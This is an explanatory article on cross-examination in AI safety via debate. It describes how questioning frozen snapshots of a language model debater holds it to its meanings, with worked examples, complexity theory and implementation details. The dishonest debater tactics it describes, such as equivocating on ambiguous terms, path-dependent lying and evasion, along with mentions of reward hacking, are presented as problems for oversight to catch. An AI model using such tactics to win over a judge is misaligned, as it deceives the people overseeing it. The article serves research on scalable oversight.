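# Cross-examining a frozen copy of a language model debater

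## Why a debater would question an earlier copy of its opponent

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two language models, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Cross-examination adds to this method by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of what happened afterwards, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. Researchers at OpenAI added cross-examination in late 2019, after watching debates between people in which the dishonest side repeatedly got away with the same trick.

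### The debate game

A physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson has a reason to give answers that look good, even if they are wrong. Training a model on human ratings has the same weakness once the model knows more than the raters. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting a second model against the first. Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to point out what is wrong with the other's case.

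Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob then mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. The judge sees only one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and that path is informative only if the debaters choose it well and the truthful side has some advantage along it. Irving and colleagues express this hope as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

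*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this question a major focus of current work. Recent results are encouraging but conditional. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that on mathematics tasks, debate training can mitigate reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the judge's score while its accuracy falls. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy, where a single model argues its case to the judge unopposed, specifically when the judge was above a certain capability level.

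### People in place of models

The OpenAI team had people play the debaters to find out how the game might go wrong. *Writeup*, the 2020 account of the work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the set-up they arrived at. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. Both understood the subject better than the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the bar that high because a small statistical edge for honesty would not have given them confidence in the mechanism.

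The early free-text debates were far from reliable. The first judges were online crowd workers, and the team suspected they were rushing. But the debates were still unreliable with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could interact with the debaters. The dishonest debater ignored questions, claimed not to understand them, or replied with new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered.

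So the team had the debaters split their case into a few short claims in each round. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, and this continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still change what their words meant.

### The iceberg with a bubble in it

In its simplest form the trick works like this. The dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true and doesn't imply Y, and on the other it implies Y and is false. Whichever half of the argument comes under attack, the debater claims to have meant the reading that saves that half. (Readers may know this as the motte-and-bailey fallacy.)

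It came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. *Thinking Physics* has a version with a bath full to the brim, and asks what happens to the water level when the iceberg melts. Nothing happens to it. A Physics Forums user, neorich, in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, relays the book's reasoning: imagine moving the bubble to the top of the berg and popping it, which changes neither the weight nor the displacement, and what is left is an ordinary iceberg, which melts into exactly as much water as it displaced. The dishonest debater argued instead that the iceberg sinks lower once the air escapes, so that its displacement increases and water spills over. That argument needs two steps:

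1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

"The iceberg's displacement" could mean the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or the volume of ice alone. Suppose the ice has a volume of 1,000 cm³, weighs 920 grams, and contains a 200 cm³ air bubble entirely below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg takes up 920 cm³ below the waterline, of which 200 is air and 720 is ice. Then the air escapes and water fills the hole. The iceberg's weight has hardly changed, so it still takes up 920 cm³, but all of that is now ice.

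| What "displacement" covers | Before the air escapes | After | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together | 920 cm³ | 920 cm³ | false | true |
| Ice alone | 720 cm³ | 920 cm³ | true | false |

On the first reading, step 1 fails because the total has not changed. On the second, more ice is under water, but it only fills space the bubble used to occupy, so nothing spills and step 2 fails. A debater who never has to pick a reading can still defend each step separately.

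The honest debater can ask its live opponent which reading it meant, but that opponent has followed the whole debate so far and knows which step is under attack. It will answer "ice alone" when step 1 is challenged and "ice and air" when step 2 is. The honest debater can then try to explain to the judge that its opponent relied on the opposite reading a round earlier. Barnes and colleagues found that this might work sometimes but not reliably. The point is hard to follow, and a debater had 250 characters for an entire argument.

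Asking before choosing which step to challenge works better, and Barnes and colleagues grant that it would be enough if there were always just two readings, but there are usually more. The displacement could be of air as well as water. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. neorich got stuck close to this point, reasoning that the trapped air weighs something and that the water level must therefore drop a little when it leaves. (If the air in the bubble is as dense as the air outside, the buoyancy cancels its weight and the level doesn't change.) Pinning down every such term in advance would use up the judge's attention, and the dishonest debater can still exploit any term left open. The judge also can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater with so few characters will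 be ambiguous too.

### Commit or contradict

To stop the meanings from shifting, Barnes considered having each debater write down at the start every claim it would need, but gave up the idea. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said this was intractable because the argument could go to too many places, especially if an opponent was looking for one the list didn't cover. Chelsea Voss suggested the solution, which was to question a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after making it.

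In the iceberg example, the honest debater is the examiner and goes back to the point where the opponent wrote the sentence about displacement. The examiner asks a copy of the opponent from that point whether the word covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy has no information about which step the examiner will attack, so it has no basis for choosing the more convenient reading. This questioning happens outside the main thread, which is the sequence of arguments that both debaters and the judge see. The examiner then quotes whichever exchange (one question and its answer) supports its case.

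If the copy answers "only the ice", the examiner attacks step 2 and quotes the answer. If it answers "ice and air", the examiner attacks the other part of the argument, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower with the ice, and the total displacement doesn't change. If the copy's answer varies between runs, the examiner can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. So the dishonest debater must either commit to one version of the argument, which exposes the step where that version fails, or be inconsistent in a way the judge can see. This has nearly the same effect as having the whole argument in writing from the start, but only the answers to the examiner's questions have to be written out.

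The same reasoning applies to more than ambiguous words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the problem as "path-dependent lying", in which a dishonest debater can call a proposition true along one path through the tree of arguments and false along another. In its version of the remedy, a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to calling the proposition true or false. The answer goes back into the main debate, where contradicting it is penalized.

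The copy's third option is to say nothing definite. It might reply that neither reading is right, or that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the examiner can rephrase the question to meet the stated objection and, if the copy still won't answer, show the judge that it is being evasive. A debater whose copy would not say whether some claim C is true should not be able to rest its argument on C later, because the examiner can produce the refusal. An argument has to contain specific claims somewhere, so the debater should not be able to evade indefinitely.

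This seems mostly right, but some questions are badly framed, and an honest debater will sometimes have to say so. The judge then has to tell a fair objection from a dodge in a subject the judge doesn't know. Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest strategy might still break cross-examination, probably through some mixture of evasion and inconsistency. They write that the mechanism seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they give no accuracy figures for debates with and without it, so the case for commit-or-contradict rests on the argument above.

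### What a person cannot do and a model can

The human debaters could not do any of this, since nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind, so the team designed substitutes. In one, a debater who got an unexpected answer in cross-examination could have the debate rewound to the relevant round. The opponent then committed to an answer, and the debate continued from that point. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep rewinding indefinitely.

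The other substitute used teams of two. If a debater suspected that later events had shaped an opponent's answer, the opponent's partner, who had seen the debate only up to the earlier point, answered the same question. The challenger's partner then saw both answers and guessed which one came from the partner who had seen less of the debate. A correct guess won the debate. The researchers had not tried this version when they described it, and one reader soon pointed out a flaw. A side that expects to lose should challenge even if it suspects nothing, because a blind guess is right half the time.

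With a language model, no substitute is necessary. What a model writes next depends on its weights, the numbers fixed during training, and on its context, all the text it receives before writing its next output. The weights stay the same during a debate, so the debater's only record of the debate is its context, which a program can save. A snapshot is the exact context a debater had at a chosen earlier moment. A frozen copy is a fresh run of the same model from that snapshot, with no access to anything said later. Since models usually pick their words partly at random, several frozen copies from one snapshot can answer the same question differently. An examiner would use these differences to catch a debater that has no settled meaning.

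Ordinary software for using language models already works in much this way. The main programming interface for Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, is stateless by default: the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. A caller who wants a frozen copy can therefore send the history up to the chosen point, add the examiner's question and leave out the rest. (A newer option, which Anthropic offers in beta, lets the server hold the conversation for a short time, and there the caller would need more care.)

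Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the simplest illustration of the result, in which Bob uses his second turn to question a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, likewise call cross-examination natural for language models. They suggest running several copies of the model or, more efficiently, querying the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context. The second option removes the whole debate, whereas Hubinger's copy of Alice still has everything up to her own move.

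Cross-examination addresses ambiguity, but it does not solve the separate problem of arguments too large for either debater to check. Later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), address that problem.

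## The original rules and the properties the copies must have

Barnes and colleagues included cross-examination in a longer set of debate rules, and several of its details make sense only in the context of a full round. A round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Both simultaneously write an argument of two to four short claims, so neither can react to the other. The statement a debater defends and its supporting claims can total at most 250 characters. Then both debaters object to whatever they dispute in the other's argument, again simultaneously and within 250 characters. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections against it.

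One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The rules don't specify how to pick it, so the team let the dishonest debater pick, which is the harshest option for the honest side. When the debate reaches its depth limit or no challenged objection is left, the judge reads the final round, with the earlier rounds for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it.

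### The cross-examination rule

In place of an argument, a debater may cross-examine:

1. The examiner picks a piece of earlier text, which can be a claim, an objection, or an answer from an earlier cross-examination.
2. The examiner writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
3. A frozen copy of whoever wrote that text answers, also in at most 200 characters. The copy dates from directly after its author finished the argument, the objections or the answer that the question is about.
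4. The examiner can ask the question a moderate number of times (the writeup suggests 10) and choose which answer to show.
5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript where the examiner's argument would have gone, with a note of who was answering.

The rule allows follow-up questions, because an answer is also a text that the examiner can pick. A copy restored to the moment after its first answer has the first question and its reply in its context, but nothing later from the main thread. If the reply is vague, the examiner can question the same copy further.

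A contradiction counts for a lot under these rules because the judge is supposed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater therefore loses if there is compelling evidence that they lied or misled, and the judge treats anything both debaters agree on as true. Barnes and colleagues grant that the assumption may be false, but argue that it only has to work when one side really is honest. If the judge prefers the honest side more than half the time in those debates, whatever the dishonest side tries, then honesty is the best strategy.

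### Counting primes

The writeup illustrates the rule with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8. The next round covers only the primes up to 10. The dishonest debater says there are 5, and the honest debater says there are 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach a count of 5, the dishonest debater splits the range again and counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

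The trick is that "between" can include or exclude 5. If it includes 5, the upper range has two primes, 5 and 7, but the lower range has already counted 5, so the two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap and the upper one contains only 7.

Before writing any objection, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. So the honest debater doesn't object to the argument's structure, and objects instead that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. No challenged objections remain after that, and the judge has to check five numbers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't support the total.

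The examiner asks its questions before choosing an objection, so it can use the answers to make that choice. The judge doesn't see the questioning when it happens, but the examiner can show the exchange later if the dishonest debater goes back to the other reading.

In the discussion under the writeup, one commenter extends this into a general definition, in which a debater's question means whatever a snapshot of that debater, taken when it wrote the question, would say it means. But if a debater asked "should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?", its snapshot couldn't say whether that is the same question as "should I eat potatoes tonight?", because that depends on the other debater's opinion, which the snapshot doesn't have. The commenter is also less sure how to handle the question at the top of the debate, since a person wrote it and there is no snapshot to consult.

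### Three announced games, two of them described

The writeup announces three real games that approximate copying a debater: one for two teams of two people, one for machine learning systems, and one for two people that may take exponentially long. It describes both games for people but does not spell out the one for machine learning systems. Anyone building that game has to work from the rule above, the theory, and whatever carries over from the games for people.

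In the version of the game for two people, the debate rewinds after an unexpected answer. If a debate reaches its end without rewinding, each debater could predict every answer it wanted to use, which Barnes and colleagues treat as equivalent to having had the answers in writing from the start. Each surprise requires a replay, so the game can take a long time. For this reason, they wanted the two players to talk openly enough that surprises would be rare.

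In the team game, the opponent's partner answers the challenged question from the earlier point, and the challenger's partner reads the entire debate and then guesses which answer is which. Both debaters can write unlimited notes explaining what they mean. The partners can read these notes, but the judge can't.

Readers found several problems with this besides the incentive for a losing team to gamble on a blind guess. A challenge brings the challenger's partner up to date on the whole debate, while the opponent's partner learns only about the early rounds. So a team could challenge just to pass information to its own partner, such as which of two conflicting answers it needs the partner to pick. If each debate allows only one challenge, the dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from challenging.

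Another reader proposed dropping the guesser. The examiner would ask a yes-or-no question and win outright if the debater and the partner gave different answers. The same reader noted that the examiner could then ask a question so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well disagree about it. Someone else pointed out that a team could agree to answer "yes" to everything. Flipping the wording of the question at random might stop that, unless the team could tell which version it had. Yes-or-no questions are also less effective at catching cheats. In a game where one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it, a cheat can keep switching to new words that fit every answer so far. Asking for the word itself would expose this much faster than asking about its properties one at a time.

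Most of these problems go away with language models. There is no partner to brief, and asking a pointless question gets the examiner only an answer. Abstruse questions are still a problem, because two frozen copies of an honest model can also disagree by chance.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a second reason to want copies. In the theoretical version of debate, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues showed that such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues claim that debate with cross-examination can settle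 any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution may be exponentially long.

A colouring puzzle shows where the extra power comes from. A network with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes is far too large to write down, as is any colouring of it, but a short program can describe the network by computing which nodes are neighbours. One debater claims that three colours are enough to colour the whole network so that no two neighbours match. If the examiner asks in the main thread for the colours of two neighbours, the debater can name two different ones whether or not such a colouring exists.

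Suppose the examiner asks one copy for the colour of a node and another copy for the colour of a neighbouring node. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so both have to answer from a colouring the debater settled on beforehand. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and an examiner who knows which pair can show it to the judge. If the debater answers at random instead of settling on a colouring, several copies asked about the same node will give different colours. The copies' answers therefore commit the debater to a full colouring, even though nobody writes it down and the judge sees only two of its colours. The copies must not share a memory, because a copy that could see the colour given for the first node would choose a different one for the second.

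The argument in the writeup is instead about a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps and whose memory at any moment is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false final state. In each round it describes the state halfway through the disputed stretch, and the honest debater picks the half that contains an error. Narrowing about a billion steps down to one would take thirty rounds. But the dishonest debater can only describe the states loosely, and after a couple of rounds its description of the midpoint may fit exponentially many states. Some of these are consistent with the first half and others with the second, so whichever half the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater can choose a state consistent with that half.

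Copies from the start of the debate remove that freedom. The examiner can ask such a copy for a single bit (a 0 or a 1) of the memory at a single moment. If the copies give one answer more than half the time for every bit, these majority answers form a complete record of the computation. The honest debater can then argue as if its opponent had published that record, and follow it to a wrong step.

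At that last step, the dishonest debater has to state in the main thread the few bits that the step involves. If they match the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the examiner asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit until one gives the majority answer. Each try works more than half the time, so the chance that ten tries all fail is less than one in a thousand. Once a copy gives the majority answer, the judge has two different values for the same bit from the same debater.

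There is a precedent for this in work on games from the 1990s. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied two all-powerful players, one arguing "yes" and the other "no", before a polynomial-time referee. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the results. If both players see everything, the game decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the "yes" player has imperfect recall, meaning that it forgets some of what happened earlier in the game, and the "no" player remembers everything, the game decides exactly NEXP. If both players remember everything but the referee hides some moves from them, the game decides EXP, which lies between the two (its problems take exponential time, with no long solution supplied). So by this classification, the game can decide more problems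 when the "yes" player forgets than when the referee hides moves from both players. A game in which both players forget is closer to cross-examination, where either side can face questions, but the 1995 result for that game was almost but not quite exact.

These are statements about perfect players. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post from July 2020, lists debate with cross-examination by the complexity class it reaches and notes that the listed classes are lower bounds. It adds that plain debate reaches a smaller class if one drops perfect play and counts only what a polynomial-time human can verify. I would not read the step to NEXP as a forecast of how much better a debate between language models will go. An implementer can still use the mechanism behind it, which is that answers given without knowledge of one another commit a debater to more than it could ever write out.

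Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in 2018 in a much simpler game, without any copies. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time alone and 88.9% of the time with debaters when the liar had to commit to its lie in advance. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. They call the commitment crucial because a liar does much better when it can adapt its lie to how the game goes.

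### Independent copies in the 2023 theorems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally define debate with cross-examination in Definition 5.2. Both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge can choose parts of the transcript to read instead of reading all of it.

Their setting is more realistic about computing power than the 2020 theory. A task is a procedure of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement, and the honest debater must manage with not much more work than carrying out the procedure once. Theorem 5.3 covers any yes-or-no problem that such a procedure decides. It says that a debate with cross-examination always gives the right answer when the honest side plays correctly, at these costs:

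- the honest debater's work grows as T log T
- the judge's work grows as l log T, where l is the length of one question to human judgement
- the number of human judgements the judge needs stays constant, however large T is

In the protocol behind the theorem, debater A writes out a full transcript of the procedure. Debater B then points to one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on. The judge reads only that step and those entries, then checks the step. If A's transcript is correct, any step B points to will pass the check. If A's final answer is wrong, the transcript must contain a wrong step, and an honest B can find it by running the procedure itself.

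In Theorem 5.1, the corresponding result without cross-examination, the judge checks about log T complete states of the procedure's memory, or about twenty for a million steps. With cross-examination, the judge checks one step and never looks at a complete state.

None of those three steps involves questioning a copy, though. The saving comes from the second half of the definition, which lets the judge read selectively from a transcript that A can no longer change. A transcript and a set of frozen copies serve the same purpose here, because A can't adjust the answers from either after hearing B's complaint. But the proof of Theorem 5.3 doesn't show that a set of copies would be as consistent as a transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also uses "cross-examination" in this broader sense, to mean that one debater performs a computation and the other verifies a single step.

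The protocol does use copies when human judgement varies. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and one step is to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. People would disagree, so A states the probability that a human rater would say yes, perhaps 3/4. A yes or no must then be drawn at random, with that probability of yes, and neither debater can be trusted to make the draw.

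To draw a yes with probability 3/4, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the copies say 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is and the other doesn't depend on it. The numbers come from copies that haven't seen each other's number because, in the main thread, whoever named a number second could choose it to get the result it wanted. If B disputes the 3/4 probability, it stops the debate there, and human raters judge the disputed question enough times to estimate the true probability.

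"Enough times" can be a very large number, depending on K, which measures how far errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. With the paper's printed constants, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement (192d² log 100, with d = 150K). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and advise trusting the constants there over the printed ones. With either set of constants, an implementer can use the theorem to see how the number of samples grows, but not to decide how many to plan for.

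The Lean version also takes its random numbers from outside the debate. This also works better in practice, because language models asked for a random number tend to favour some numbers over others, while the program running the debate can draw one properly. With that change, neither protocol still uses the copies. The 2023 results support the general idea of holding a debater to answers it can't revise, but they provide little evidence about whether copies of a language model will behave as the 2020 argument requires.

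They also assume that the procedure breaks down into steps that people can judge and that the debaters can feasibly carry out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post about the same paper, examines what happens when the human-readable version is too long. If the debaters instead work in larger steps and expand only the disputed one, A can split a problem into parts so that one of the answers is wrong and neither debater can identify which. B then has no way to choose a step to attack, and questioning a copy of A doesn't help because the copy can't identify the wrong answer either. Prover-estimator debate addresses this problem but drops direct counterarguments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bringing them back, along with cross-examination, as an open problem.

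### Three definitions of the copy

The third description is the memory-erasing version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which a debater can use at any point. The three versions share a name but put different text in the copy's context and use its answer differently.

| | Text the copy still has | Who can ask | Form of the question | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues (2020) | The debate up to the text in question | Either debater | Free text, up to 200 characters | The examiner chooses whether to show it |
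| Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) | The task, with earlier debate messages removed | Either debater or the judge | Whatever the protocol needs, such as a number | The protocol uses it directly |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) | No memory of the debate | Either debater | Is this proposition true or false? | It goes into the main debate, and contradicting it brings a penalty |

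When a word is ambiguous, as in the iceberg debate, only the 2020 version lets the examiner question a copy that used the word in the debate. A copy with the debate removed never wrote the sentence about "between 5 and 10". If the examiner quotes the phrase to it, the copy can say how it would read those words, and a language model will probably give the most common reading. That isn't evidence of which meaning the debater was relying on when it wrote them, so the opponent can fairly reply that it meant something else.

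The 2025 version has a related weakness. If a copy answers "true" to "there are two primes between 5 and 10", the debater can decide afterwards whether "between" includes 5. The examiner has to remove the ambiguity first, by asking whether there are two primes greater than 5 and at most 10. This works when the examiner already knows which word is ambiguous. But a true-or-false answer is much easier to check for contradictions than a 200-character explanation, so a program could apply the penalty without waiting for the judge to notice a contradiction. This version is best suited to catching path-dependent lying about a precise statement.

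The argument for NEXP uses copies from yet another moment, the start of the debate. Their context ends there, but it includes the question and their assigned side. Removing "earlier messages" may also remove this information, depending on where the software stores the instructions. A copy without an assigned side may give its best guess at the truth. That could be useful to an examiner, but it is no longer a commitment by the debater that wrote the argument.

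### What language models may fail to supply

The arguments in this section only hold if the copies know nothing about what happened after they were frozen. A program can keep that information out of a language model's context, but the examiner's question is harder to control, because a copy asked about one particular word can infer that the word is probably being challenged.

The copies must also not communicate. Separate runs satisfy this as long as they share no memory feature, file or tool through which one could read another's answers. Running on the same weights doesn't count as communication. In the theoretical game, a debater can choose a strategy before the debate begins for all its copies to follow. But that strategy could be a stock evasion, like that of the human team that always says "yes". A copy in the theoretical game has to answer with a bit, while a language model can write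 a paragraph without committing to any answer.

The most doubtful requirement is that the examiner can predict the answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters, being copies, know everything the other knows, including how often it would give each answer to a question. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, since two copies of one person racing to solve different puzzles would each think about their own puzzle and learn little about the other's. Someone else in the discussion suggested sharing the model's internal activations as well as its weights, which would in effect consult one model twice, but was fairly uncertain about such details. The assumption is even less likely to hold if the debaters write private reasoning, because each then works from text the other can't see. Hubinger's proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* would give debaters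 tools for inspecting the internals of earlier versions of each other, which might help them know more of what the other knows if the tools were good enough.

This matters more in larger arguments. In the prime-counting debate, the examiner doesn't need to predict anything because it can ask about the one doubtful phrase before choosing an objection. With a computation of 2ⁿ steps, it can't ask about every bit, so it has to know where the contradiction is before it starts. Most real debates will fall between these, with more doubtful terms than the examiner can ask about. The dishonest debater also has a reason to be hard for the examiner to predict while staying consistent with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues expected that this might make training unstable.

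Finally, the theory assumes the honest debater has a fixed true answer to every question, so its copies never disagree. Language models do disagree with themselves, especially on difficult questions. An examiner who can ask a question ten times and show the judge only one answer will therefore sometimes find a contradiction in an honest debater, which is the same kind of evidence that is supposed to expose a liar.

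## Choosing the point in the debate at which the copy is taken

The full rule in the 2020 writeup ends the copy's context directly after the text in question. A copy given too little of the debate may lack the context to interpret its own words, which can make an honest debater appear to contradict itself. If the copy is given too much, it can fit its answer to the attack.

### Four places to cut

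Suppose A and B take turns in the iceberg debate. The message list starts with a system prompt that gives A its side and the rules, followed by the question. In A1, A states that the water spills over once the air escapes. B replies in B1 that the level stays the same. In A2, A argues that the water spills over because the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases. B disputes in B2 that the displacement increases, and A explains in A3 that it meant only the ice. B is now about to ask a copy of A what "displacement" meant in A2.

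| Where the program cuts | System prompt | Question | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut (the live debater) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Directly after A2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| End of the second round | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Start of the debate | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| No debate context | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

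If the copy is taken directly after A2, it has the sentence and everything that led up to it, but none of the dispute about it. B can ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice, without quoting anything more. A dishonest debater still has some freedom, because it may have written the sentence without settling on a meaning, and its copy can guess from the question that the word matters.

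Taking the copy at the end of the round includes B2, the one message the copy shouldn't have. B2 attacks the claim that the displacement increases, and "only the ice" is the reading that saves this claim, so the copy will probably answer as the live debater did in A3, and B will learn nothing about A2. Several copies taken at this point can still show whether A3 was just one of several incompatible replies that A might have given to B2.

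A copy taken at the start of the debate knows its side but has never used the word "displacement". B can ask it directly whether the total volume of ice and air below the waterline goes up when the air escapes. The copy has to answer before anyone has attacked anything, so it suits questions about facts that A will need whichever way the debate goes. It doesn't suit questions about wording, because it never wrote A2, and quoting the sentence to it would reveal part of the later debate.

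A copy with no debate context receives only B's question, so B also has to describe the tub, the ice and the bubble, and can slant the description. The copy's answers reflect only what the model believes when it has no side to defend, so a dishonest A can disown them.

To clarify an ambiguous word, B should question a copy of A taken directly after the statement that contains it. If A had already used the word in A1, B should use a copy taken directly after A1, because A had read B1 by the time it wrote A2 and may have shifted the meaning in response. B could also put the same question to copies from both points and compare the answers. These recommendations are inferred from what each copy has read. Barnes and colleagues give no measurements comparing copies taken at different points.

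### When both debaters write at once

Under the 2020 rules, the debaters write their arguments simultaneously, so B writes B2 without having read A2 and can't attack A2 in it. A copy of A that has B2 therefore learns less than it would if the debaters took turns, but it can still see which way B is arguing. For example, if B2 stresses that the iceberg's weight hasn't changed, A's copy can work out that total displacement will be the next issue.

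But a round under those rules also includes objections and each debater's decision to concede or challenge them, so a copy taken at the end of the round has every objection to its own argument in its context. The writeup is slightly inconsistent about when to take the copy. Its short outline gives "the version after the end of the first round" as an example of a copy that a debater may question, while the full rule takes the copy directly after its author finished writing. An implementer should follow the full rule, because a copy with the objections in its context could use them to work out which step to protect.

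Simultaneous turns also make it easy to build the wrong snapshot. Suppose the program keeps one shared transcript in which A2 comes just before B2. If it copies B by cutting this transcript after B2, the copy will have A2 in its context, although B wrote B2 without seeing it. The program should save each debater's own context when that debater finishes writing. This problem doesn't come up with alternating turns, because B has read A2 before writing B2.

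### What else goes into the snapshot

The copy must have the same system prompt as the live debater, including its assigned side. Adding a line that tells the copy it is now under cross-examination would give it an instruction that the debater lacked when it wrote the statement. Explaining cross-examination to both debaters at the start avoids this.

The snapshot should also include the documents and tool results that A had when it wrote its statement. If A searched for the density of ice before writing A2, the snapshot should contain the page that search returned, because a new search might return a different one. Some software shortens or summarises old messages when a context gets too long. The snapshot then needs the shortened version, since A wrote its statement from that.

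During training, the weights are also part of the snapshot, because each update changes them. A copy that runs after an update is a slightly different debater from the one that wrote the statement. The trainer can finish the questioning before the next update, or store the weights and record with each snapshot which version wrote the statement. With a commercial model, the equivalent is to record the exact model version and the settings that control how randomly it picks words.

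The program needs to save all the text A has processed, including the private reasoning A wrote just before its visible statement, but not the model's internal state. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the intermediate results a model stores for text it has already processed depend only on that text and the weights, so a copy with both can compute them again.

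Suppose A noted privately before A2 that it would count only the ice. A copy that has this note can report it, while a copy without it has to work out what the sentence meant, much as any other reader would. Whether the note is kept depends on the provider, and Kocakir and Ugurdag summarise the documentation as it stood in late 2026. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations that drop the reasoning after each turn and keep only inputs and outputs, though developers can send saved reasoning items back or opt in to including earlier reasoning in the next turn. Anthropic's interface removes earlier reasoning on older Claude models and keeps it by default on newer ones.

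Private reasoning can be restored, but an implementer shouldn't assume that it is. To check, an implementer can have the model write a random word in its private reasoning, restore a copy from just after that turn, and ask the copy for the word. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save all the text itself.

The live debater should keep its reasoning as well. Otherwise the copy will have a better record of what A2 meant, and an honest A could contradict its copy simply because it no longer has that reasoning.

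### Meanings that nobody fixed

Even a complete snapshot can't restore a decision that the model never wrote down. Kocakir and Ugurdag demonstrate this with Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. A language model playing host can't retain a number it picks without writing it down, because its next turn starts from the text of the conversation, which doesn't contain the number.

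They played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. In every game, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted its own answers, for the first time between the fourth and seventh turns. It also rejected a guess that was the only number still compatible with everything it had said. At the end it either named a number that clashed with most of its answers or said it had forgotten. Five games with one product is a small sample, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that product keeps any reasoning between turns, but the argument about missing text predicts this failure.

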